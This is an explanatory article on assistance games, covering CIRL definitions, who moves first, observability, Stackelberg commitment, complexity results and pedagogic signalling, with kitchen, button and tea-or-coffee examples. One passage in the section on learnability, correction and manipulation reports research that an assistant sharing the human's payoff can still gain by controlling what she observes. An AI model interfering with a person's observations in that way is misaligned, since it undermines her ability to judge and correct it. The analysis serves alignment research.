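# Who moves first and who sees what in assistance games: effects on learning, correction and manipulation

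## What an assistance game is and where timing enters

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together on a task whose goal only the person knows. Both receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to work against the other. The payoff depends on the goal, which the machine has to infer from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the name CIRL and the form that most later work builds on. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, the hidden-goal model, which treats the person as part of the environment instead of as a player.

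The assistance game grew out of two flaws that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw in building assistants with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an actor's payoff from the actor's behaviour. First, an assistant that adopts the payoff it infers from a human who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself rather than for her. Second, the methods assume that the human does her task efficiently, as if alone, which leaves no room for explaining or demonstrating anything. In an assistance game, the assistant always maximises the human's payoff, whatever that turns out to be. Teaching and learning are worthwhile because they raise this shared payoff, so the modeller doesn't have to add them as aims.

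### A kitchen with one informed cook

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). She cannot tell the assistant which, a restriction meant to mimic people's difficulty specifying what they want. At every step, she and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing. Both score 1 if they finish the dish she wanted and 0 otherwise.

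Timing matters here even if the assistant knows which recipe the human wants. Both recipes take one unit of meat, so if both cooks reach for the meat in the same step, they can make neither dish. A cook who sees the other's choice first can avoid this. Timing also affects how soon the assistant can use clues about the recipe. If the human starts with tomatoes, an assistant that chooses afterward can use that clue immediately, while one that chooses at the same time has to wait a step.

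### The formal definition

The 2016 game consists of these parts:

- S, the world states. In the kitchen, a state is the number of units of each ingredient prepared so far.
- Aᴴ and Aᴬ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. Each cook has four: three ingredients, or nothing.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), the transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state s′ after the two actions. In the kitchen the counts simply go up.
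- Θ, the set of possible goals θ. Here it holds two recipes; for a programming assistant it could hold sets of tests that the code should pass.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and goals. Both players know it, but only the human sees which θ came up.
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

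The players want to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t.

A policy is a rule that maps everything a player has observed to an action. The human's policy πᴴ can use θ, but the assistant's policy πᴬ cannot. For example, "tomatoes first if I want soup, otherwise bread" is a human policy for the opening step.

The assistant holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule when the human acts:

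b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) · b(θ′), with the sum running over all goals θ′.

Suppose the assistant initially thinks the human is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. A human who wants a sandwich always starts with bread, while one who wants soup starts with bread half the time and tomatoes half the time. When the assistant sees bread, the probability it assigns to soup falls to (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = ⅓. If a human who wants soup always started with tomatoes instead, seeing bread would lower that probability to zero. What the assistant can infer from an action therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

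A best response is a policy that maximises a player's expected payoff given the other player's policy. If the human always starts soup with tomatoes and sandwiches with bread, the assistant's best response is to help with the soup once tomatoes appear and with the sandwich once bread does. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected payoff of all pairs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is optimal, and an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) helps to show why. The human presses a blue or a red button, and the assistant then picks up a blue or a red object. They always succeed if each button stands for its own colour, and also if the meanings are swapped, so there are two optimal pairs and the players need some way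 to settle on one. Another Nash equilibrium is for the human always to press blue and the assistant always to pick up the red object. If she is equally likely to want either colour, they succeed only half the time, yet neither can do better by changing policy alone, because the assistant ignores her presses and they carry no information about what she wants.

### What the modeller still has to decide

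The list of parts does not specify who acts first, among other things. In the 2016 game, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously at each step, and each sees the other's action only afterwards. A modeller can still make the players take turns, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do in a variant about making paperclips and staples. There, the state includes a round number, the assistant's action has no effect in the first round, and the human's has none in the second.

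Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead specify the order of moves in the rules. In each step the human acts, the assistant sees her action, and then it acts. The assistant therefore chooses using its updated belief, whereas the assistant in the 2016 game uses the belief it had at the start of the step. Fisac and colleagues used the reverse order in an earlier kitchen game, where the human sees the assistant's action before committing to her own. They reasoned that people can usually predict a robot's next action from its beginning. Her choice is then partly a reaction to the assistant's action, so the likelihood in Bayes' rule has to condition on that action.

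The assistant also moves first in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

Another decision is whether both players see the world. In all the games so far they do, or at least the human has all the information the assistant has. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. A partially observable assistance game adds to the definition above a set of possible observations for each player, Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, and an observation rule O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), which gives the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ once their actions have led to state s′. Each player's policy can then use only that player's own observations and actions. With a suitable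 choice of T and O, the game can represent either player moving first or both moving at once, and it can hide an earlier action from the player who moves later.

A modeller also has to specify what the human knows about the assistant's policy. The optimal policy pair in the 2016 game assumes that the human and the assistant coordinate perfectly before she learns θ. When she cannot see the whole world, what she knows about the policy also affects what she can conclude from her observations. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state, meaning probabilities that match the true frequencies. If the assistant changes its policy between plays, knowing the starting policy and the rule by which it changes is enough. A calibrated prior over policies is also enough. Real users may not know this much about a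 deployed assistant.

| Formulation | Who acts first | What the later player sees | Who sees the world | Must the human know the assistant's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Neither; moves are simultaneous | Each sees the other's action after the step | Both see the state; only the human sees θ | Yes, for an optimal pair |
| Human-first game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | The human, in every step | The assistant sees her action before choosing | Both see the state; only the human sees θ | Yes, to foresee how the assistant will respond |
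| Off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The assistant | The human sees the proposal, if the assistant waits | The human knows what the proposed action is worth; the assistant has a prior | No; she compares that worth with zero |
| Partially observable game of Emmons and colleagues | Any order | Whatever the observation rule provides | Each may see only a part | Left open; it affects whether her beliefs are calibrated |

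### Why observability changes the computation

Who sees what also determines how hard it is to find an optimal pair. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single decision-maker sees the state and acts. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker has incomplete observations and must act on a belief about the state. A decentralised POMDP has several decision-makers with a common payoff, each with their own observations. For problems with a finite number of steps, earlier work had shown that MDPs are P-complete, so polynomial-time algorithms can solve them, and that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, with exact algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that decentralised POMDPs are NEXP-complete even with only two decision-makers. This means that no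 polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, and an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time.

Their proof illustrates the difficulty. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each player. Each player names a tile for its position, and both are penalized if the two tiles could not belong to a single consistent tiling of the grid. Neither knows which position the other saw, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies together encode a correct tiling of the entire grid, which is exponentially larger than the description of the game.

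An assistance game has two decision-makers, which can make a problem very hard to solve. The 2016 game is easier because the human knows everything the assistant knows, plus θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the pair with one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see and so doesn't see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule with one action for each possible goal. In the kitchen, for example, it might tell the assistant to prepare bread, and tell the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The coordinator then observes the human's action and rules out the goals that don't fit. This is a POMDP whose hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so it has only |S| · |Θ| hidden states. It also follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the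 assistant's belief.

The drawback is the number of instructions, which is |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴬ|. With four actions each and two recipes, there are 4² · 4 = 64. With ten recipes, there are more than four million. An algorithm by Malik and colleagues avoids searching most of them. It plans backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates a human action it already has the assistant's planned reply. It can then work out which action is best for a human with each goal and discard every other decision rule, which leaves |Aᴬ| options, or four in the kitchen. On a version with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

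Assistance games are still hard to solve in general, since POMDPs are hard too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even one of the simplest repeated versions is hard. In each round the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and acts, and the round ends. A pair of policies is two look-up tables, one from goals to human actions and one from human actions to assistant actions. With ten goals and four actions each, there are about 268 million pairs. Over enough rounds, the average reward of the paper's algorithms approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm. This limit holds even if a single planner chooses both tables,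 so the difficulty doesn't come only from the two players having to learn separately.

Another approach is to fix the human's policy in advance. She then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant's best response is the solution to an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AssistanceZero*, training an assistant against a model of human play in the building game Minecraft. The goal could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than twenty possible goals. The assistant cut the simulated human's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. However, a fixed human model cannot adapt its policy to the assistant. It may contain teaching habits that the modeller put there, but it cannot develop new ones in response.

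Everything above assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant has a sensor of its own, the human can no longer compute the belief on which the assistant will act, so the coordinator's trick takes more computation. Emmons and colleagues point out that partially observable assistance games are equivalent to two-player decentralised POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general. Researchers on user interfaces have met the same difficulty. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) model a user and an assistant who take turns, and show that the model is as general as a partially observable game in which the two may have different payoffs. They note that every workable framework relies on extra assumptions, such as a known human policy.

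Computing an optimal pair does not ensure that two separate players will follow it, because the coordinator is fictional. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each player will pick. In the button example, a planner can choose either colour code, but a real human and assistant may choose different ones and fail every time.

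### Learnability, correction and manipulation

Expected payoff is the measure of success within the model. People who design assistants usually care about other properties too, and the order of moves affects each of them differently.

Learnability is how fast and how surely the assistant infers θ. A natural measure is the probability the assistant assigns to the true goal after a given number of steps. In the opening-move example, an assistant that sees bread is two-thirds sure of a sandwich under one human policy and certain under the other. High learnability and high payoff don't always go together. Both recipes need some bread and one unit of meat, so the assistant can be useful for a while without learning anything. Extra certainty raises the payoff only when it would change an action.

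Correction opportunity is whether the human can still change the result after seeing the assistant's choice. She needs a later move, knowledge of what the assistant chose, and an action that can change the result. In the off-switch game, she has all three before anything has happened. In the 2016 game, she sees the assistant's action only after the step is over, so whether she can correct it depends on whether the action can be undone. In the kitchen example, tomatoes added to the sandwich stay there because no action removes an ingredient. In Minecraft, she can break a block. When the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained built walls too high, the human broke one block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

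Manipulation is a risk when the assistant gains by distorting what the human believes or wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on the human's approval. This removes the motive to fool a rater, but an assistant that shares the human's payoff can still gain by controlling what she sees if doing so raises that payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that such cases exist. The basic definition doesn't allow the assistant to change what she wants, because her goal, θ, is fixed during play. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, goals vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is set before the first move, so the assistant can't influence it. To study an assistant that shifts the human's goals, a modeller has to let θ depend on the assistant's actions.

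## Acting first, committing first and seeing first are different things

A user who writes to a chatbot acts first. But the assistant committed first, in the sense that the developer had already fixed the model's weights and the user chooses the wording in light of how the model tends to respond. Neither order determines what each of them sees. The assistant has read the message, but the user may never see the searches behind the reply.

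"Moves first" can refer to three orders. The order of action is who acts earlier in time. The order of commitment is who fixes their policy first, so that the other player responds to that policy. The order of observation is what each player has seen of the world and of the other's actions when it chooses. An early action doesn't help the other player choose unless that player learns of it. If the human gives a signal at noon and the assistant acts at one o'clock without noticing it, the assistant's decision is no better informed than if they had acted simultaneously.

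### What a leader gains by committing

Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that when two firms choose how much to produce, the one that commits to a quantity first can gain an advantage over the other. More generally, in a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a policy πᴸ and a follower plays its best response, BR(πᴸ). The leader anticipates the follower's response to each policy and chooses the πᴸ that maximises its own expected payoff, uᴸ(πᴸ, BR(πᴸ)).

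Garrido-Merchán illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which each player has two actions. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays top, which gives it a higher payoff than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 2. The leader would much prefer the follower to play right, but the follower does that only if it thinks the leader is likely enough to play bottom.

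If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better still by committing to play top with some probability p. The follower then earns p from left and 1 − p from right, so it plays right as long as p is below ½. The leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.49 at p = 0.49. At exactly ½ the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Game theorists call this convention a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If the follower broke the tie the other way, the leader would get only 1.5, so a cautious leader would stay just below ½. Committing to bottom is deterministic and already raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, so Garrido-Merchán is wrong to conclude that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain.

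To get 3.5, the leader needs the follower to respond to the mixture, not to the action drawn from it. If the follower sees the coin toss, it answers top with left and bottom with right, and the leader averages 2.5. So here the leader wants the follower to know its policy without seeing its action. People use "Stackelberg" for both arrangements. For example, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a game between two language models to find errors in models of human preferences, and the follower sees the response that the leader actually wrote.

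A leader that can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in its favour. It can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, to which the follower's equilibrium strategy is a best response, and another commitment may give it a higher payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analyse all finite two-player games, including those in which ties allow several outcomes. They find that, as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs with commitment are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a shared random draw determines the action recommended to each player.

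The guarantee fails if the leader can't commit to a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, the leader wins if two coins show the same side and the follower wins if they differ. A leader that commits to heads loses because the follower will choose tails, whereas committing to a fair toss gives it an even chance, as long as the follower must choose before seeing the result. Partial commitment can also hurt the leader. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets are intervals that don't overlap, such as ranges of quantities, the leader's payoff lies between its simultaneous-play and Stackelberg payoffs. With more general collections of sets, the leader can get less than its lowest simultaneous-play payoff.

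### Who commits first when the payoff is shared

In the game with top and bottom, both players' payoffs depend on who leads. If the column player led instead, its best choice would be to commit to left, because the row player always answers with top. The row player would then get 2 instead of 3.5, and the column player would get 1 instead of 0.5.

In an assistance game this difference disappears. Write U(πᴴ, πᴬ) for the expected shared payoff of a pair of policies, averaged over goals and chance events. If the human leads with πᴴ, the assistant replies with whichever πᴬ makes U largest. She therefore looks for the πᴴ with the highest value after that reply. If the assistant leads, the two maximisations happen in the opposite order, but the result is the same:

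max over πᴴ of [max over πᴬ of U(πᴴ, πᴬ)] = max over πᴬ of [max over πᴴ of U(πᴴ, πᴬ)] = max over all pairs of U(πᴴ, πᴬ).

The optimal policy pair is therefore a Stackelberg outcome whichever side leads, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note for common-interest games in general. Ties don't matter, because when the follower is indifferent between two replies, the leader is too. Randomising doesn't help either, because the payoff of a mixture is an average over deterministic pairs, and the best of those pairs is at least as good as the average.

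The argument assumes that each policy can depend on the same information whoever commits first. The human's policy gives an action for every goal, and she commits to it before learning her goal, θ, so the commitment reveals nothing about θ. If committing first also changed what a player could see, the sets of available policies would change and the two sides of the equation could differ.

The order of commitment can still decide which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose the human wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 10 to both players and the wrong one 0. Before the assistant brews, she can tap on the counter, which costs 1. The tap has no built-in meaning, and there are three deterministic equilibria with different values:

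- She taps only for coffee, and the assistant takes silence to mean tea. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.
- She taps only for tea, and the assistant takes silence to mean coffee. This is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4, since she pays for the tap more often.
- She never taps, and the assistant brews tea whatever it hears. This is worth 6.0.

As with the coloured buttons, players who choose independently may also choose different codes, which here gives an expected payoff of −0.4. A known commitment solves both problems. If either player commits to using a tap for coffee and silence for tea, the other's only best response is to follow the same code, and they get 9.6. When both players keep adapting, which one ends up leading can depend on how fast each learns.

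The shared-payoff argument also assumes that the follower responds as the leader expects. Suppose the human forgets to tap one time in five when she wants coffee. An assistant that commits first, expecting her never to forget, brews tea when she doesn't tap, and the pair gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 9 = 8.88 on average. An assistant that chooses its policy after learning that she sometimes forgets can ask her each time which drink she wants. If answering reduces the payoff by 1, the pair gets 9.0.

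### How observation changes the best value

Changing what a player sees changes which policies that player can use. An assistant that cannot hear a tap cannot use the policy of providing coffee when it hears one. When the players share a payoff, extra information never lowers the best value they can attain, because they can agree to ignore it. When their payoffs differ, extra information for one player can hurt the other. In matching pennies, for example, a player does worse if the other can see its coin.

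Now suppose the human can also swap the drink after the assistant has brewed it, but swapping reduces the payoff by 3. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Payoff if she wants tea | Payoff if she wants coffee | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She taps only for coffee; the assistant hears and then brews | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9.6 |
| The assistant always asks, then brews | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9.0 |
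| The assistant brews tea; she swaps it if she wants coffee | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8.8 |
| The assistant cannot hear taps, and no swap is possible | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

Tapping works better than answering because the human can stay silent without effort and the assistant still learns what to brew. When the assistant always asks, she has to make the effort of answering even when she wants tea, which the assistant would have brewed anyway. In the last arrangement, she can tap before the assistant starts brewing, but the assistant doesn't perceive the tap. The best plan is therefore for her not to tap and for the assistant to brew the likelier drink. The gap of 3.6 between this and the first arrangement comes entirely from whether the assistant perceives her action.

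The ranking depends on the penalties. If a swap has a penalty of c, letting the assistant brew tea and correcting it is worth 10 − 0.4c. At c = 0.5 this is 9.8, the best of the four. Swapping beats tapping when c is below 1 and asking when c is below 2.5. The assistant also knows least when it acts under this arrangement, because it brews with only its prior belief. If it learns what she wanted, it does so afterwards, from the swap.

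Unreliable observation changes the ranking again. If the assistant misses 20% of taps and hears none, the probability that the human wants coffee is 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.12, so it still brews tea. If she can't swap the drink later, she gets 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average when she wants coffee, and the average over both preferences is 8.8. Asking, at 9.0, is now better if the assistant always hears the answer. If she can see the drink and swap it at a loss of 3, a missed tap leaves her with 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 instead of −1, and the overall average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6) = 9.36. Without the swap, asking is better than tapping once the assistant misses more than 15% of taps; with it, the threshold rises to 50%.

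### Knowing the policy instead of seeing the action

She doesn't always have to see the drink to replace it. If she knows that the assistant's policy is always to brew tea, she knows what is in the cup without looking. She can replace it with coffee when she wants coffee, and the value is still 8.8.

This stops working when the policy leaves her unsure what the assistant did. Suppose she cannot see the cup in the case with missed taps. If she wants coffee, she can tap and accept whatever comes (worth 7), skip the tap and replace the drink (also worth 7), or tap and replace the drink without knowing what it is (worth 6). The best value overall is therefore 8.8, compared with 9.36 when she can look. Seeing the cup is worth 0.56 here, but nothing when the assistant always brews tea.

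Relying on a known policy is also riskier than looking at what the assistant did. If an update made the assistant brew coffee, a human who still expected tea would lose 3 by replacing the drink with coffee when it was already coffee.

### When the follower sees the commitment imperfectly

Stackelberg's leader profits only if the follower knows what it has committed to. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen model weights as an example of a credible commitment, but users have to infer a model's policy from a limited number of replies. In economics, Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether a first mover keeps its advantage when the other player observes its action with slight errors. His answer was no. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's again coming first:

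| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better by playing C whatever the follower does, and the follower prefers to match the leader. If they move simultaneously, both play C and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 5.

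Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is right 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to play S in equilibrium, the follower would treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, because the follower would still play S, so no such equilibrium exists. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without randomising, is the simultaneous-play outcome, where the follower ignores the signal and both play C. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

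Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Suppose the signal's error rate is ε and the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. After a signal of C, it is equally likely that the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or that the leader played C and the signal was right. With these payoffs, the follower is then indifferent between S and C, so it is willing to randomise. The leader is also indifferent if the follower always answers a signal of S with S, and answers a signal of C with S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). The leader's expected payoff is then 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 4.99 when ε is 1%. As ε approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome. Turocy's calculations show that a high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate.

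This removes the discontinuity, but the pure equilibrium in which both players choose C remains, as does another mixed equilibrium in which the leader rarely plays S. The equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome also requires both players to randomise with exact probabilities that neither has a strict reason to choose. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that selects this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the positive result to more players. They show that, in games without special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noise-free game (one that rests on no empty threats) remains approximately attainable under small noise.

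Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute on economics students in Berlin, using a game similar to Bagwell's. Three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers, had signals that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Everyone played five rounds, each with a new partner. In the first round, 15 leaders in the 100% group chose S, as did 13 in the 99% group and 7 in the 90% group. The low number in the 90% group looks like support for Bagwell when the noise is noticeable, but by the fifth round the numbers were 14, 19 and 14. The number in the 100% group had reached 17 before it fell, and Huck and Müller suspected boredom was the cause. In another session with 90% accuracy, 3 of 11 leaders chose S at first, and 9 did so from the eighth round on.

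The likely reason is that followers mostly treated the signal as accurate. With noise, they answered only 16 of 212 signals of S with C. In Turocy's version of the game, a leader facing such a follower expects 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C when the signal is 90% accurate, so leaders who learn how followers behave have good reason to commit. The experiment is evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players in a very simple game. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, because followers saw few signals of C after play had settled.

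A small penalty for looking can be as damaging as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that when the follower slightly lowers its own payoff by looking at the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not see the action. A follower that is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to accept the penalty. The value of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes, because the follower can then learn something by looking. It can also return if the follower chooses how precisely to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that a mixed equilibrium with this choice preserves the full value of commitment.

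Bagwell's leader loses its advantage because it gains by abandoning S once the follower is set to answer with S. In an assistance game, neither player can raise the shared payoff by deviating alone from the optimal policy pair. If both expect that pair, it therefore remains an equilibrium even if neither can check the other's commitment. The tap in the tea-and-coffee game also differs from the signal in Bagwell's game because the assistant cannot predict it from the human's policy, since it depends on which drink she wants. When she has no other way to get the right drink, listening to the tap raises the value from 6.0 to 9.6. This gain of 3.6 justifies listening as long as any loss from doing so is no larger.

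## When the human acts first: how her actions teach the assistant

An assistance game is a signalling game if the human, who knows θ, acts first and the assistant, which doesn't, sees her action and responds using its updated belief, b′. The two share a payoff, so the assistant doesn't have to allow for bluffing, as it would if their aims differed. The main difficulty is that one action can fit several goals.

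The human's policy is separating if each goal leads her to a different action, so that the action reveals the goal. It is pooling if she does the same thing whatever she wants, which leaves the assistant with its prior. Many policies lie in between. For example, if the cook starts soup with bread half the time, she reveals her goal only when she picks up tomatoes.

Her action earns reward and also carries information. In a game with one move each, she should choose the aᴴ that maximises

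R(aᴴ; θ) + R(πᴬ(b′); θ),

where the first term is the reward from her own action and the second is the reward from the assistant's response to it. A tap on the counter to ask for coffee has only a cost in the first term, so it is worthwhile only for its effect on the second. Most actions contribute to both.

A human's action is pedagogic if she chooses it partly for what the assistant will learn. Ho and Griffiths give an example from human teaching in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021). The sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 4, 6 both consist of even numbers, but the second is a much better way to teach someone what an even number is. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can also conclude more from the same examples, which is called pragmatic inference. An assistant that uses literal inference interprets the human's action as if she were working alone.

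### Giving up a little reward to teach

In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

An expert who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item she values more. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02, and the assistant responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each item, they are worth 1, but the assistant concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own move, and the total rises from 46.9 to 51.

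Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only at ½. The example proves that acting as an expert is not always the best response, even to an assistant that expects an expert. Teaching raises the expected payoff only from 69.0 to 69.3, though, because few values of θ are close enough to ½ for it to matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a two-phase navigation task. In the learning phase, the human steered a robot around a grid while the assistant watched. In the deployment phase, the assistant controlled the robot alone from a random starting point. The reward at each place was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the assistant had to learn the weights, θ. It used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human isn't teaching.

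The simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximised φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖². Here φ(τ) is the amount of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the amount the assistant would expect from someone with goal θ, and η is the weight on teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about anywhere else, whereas the teacher visited both good spots. Over 500 random goals, the teacher's demonstrations gave the assistant better estimates of the goal and less regret, which is the reward lost by not knowing θ exactly.

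Teaching worked best when the assistant expected the teacher to make some errors. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals for which that path would be best. The simulation supports the theory but provides little evidence about how people teach, because its teacher was an algorithm that knew how the assistant would learn.

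Both sides can also learn these habits. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained two artificial agents to stack blocks, rewarding each when it could work out its own goal from its own behaviour. Suppose a red and a green block are side by side, and the teacher wants the blue block next to the green one. Moving the green block to the blue one makes this goal clear, whereas moving the blue block over would put it near both. A teacher and a learner trained this way learned faster than a standard pair, especially from few demonstrations.

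### Finding a pair of policies that fit together

In a longer task, the human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for policies in which the assistant's interpretation is consistent with how she chooses. They model the human as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses action aᴴ with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(aᴴ; θ)). Q is the payoff that the pair can expect after aᴴ, including the effect of aᴴ on the assistant's belief, and she makes fewer errors when β is larger. The assistant uses the same probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

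In one example, the human wants soup but the assistant initially believes that she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A literal assistant learns too little from this and gets the meal wrong. A pragmatic assistant, seeing the same actions, reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have chopped spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic assistant and the teaching human made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal assistant and a human who ignored what the assistant was learning. With a human who made no errors, the figures were 100% and 71%, and with a very error-prone one (β = 1) they were 29% and 24%. These comparisons change both players at once, so they can't show whether the teaching or the interpretation matters more.

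The method of Malik and colleagues made it practical to compute such pairs for larger games and to test the two sides separately. A plan for the assistant consists of an action now and a further plan for each thing the human might do. For a given plan, the value of a human action is

Q(s, θ, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · V(s′, θ; the plan that follows aᴴ),

with the sum running over the next states s′. The method keeps only the aᴴ with the highest Q for each state and goal. This modifies the Bellman update, the step that calculates today's values from tomorrow's.

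This shortcut requires the human to know the state, her goal and which plan the assistant is following, because she needs all three to evaluate the sum. She doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The update also works if she picks actions according to any known function of their Q values, such as the Boltzmann rule.

The speed-up grows with the number of recipes, from about 60 times with two recipes to about 3,500 times with three. The modified update solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

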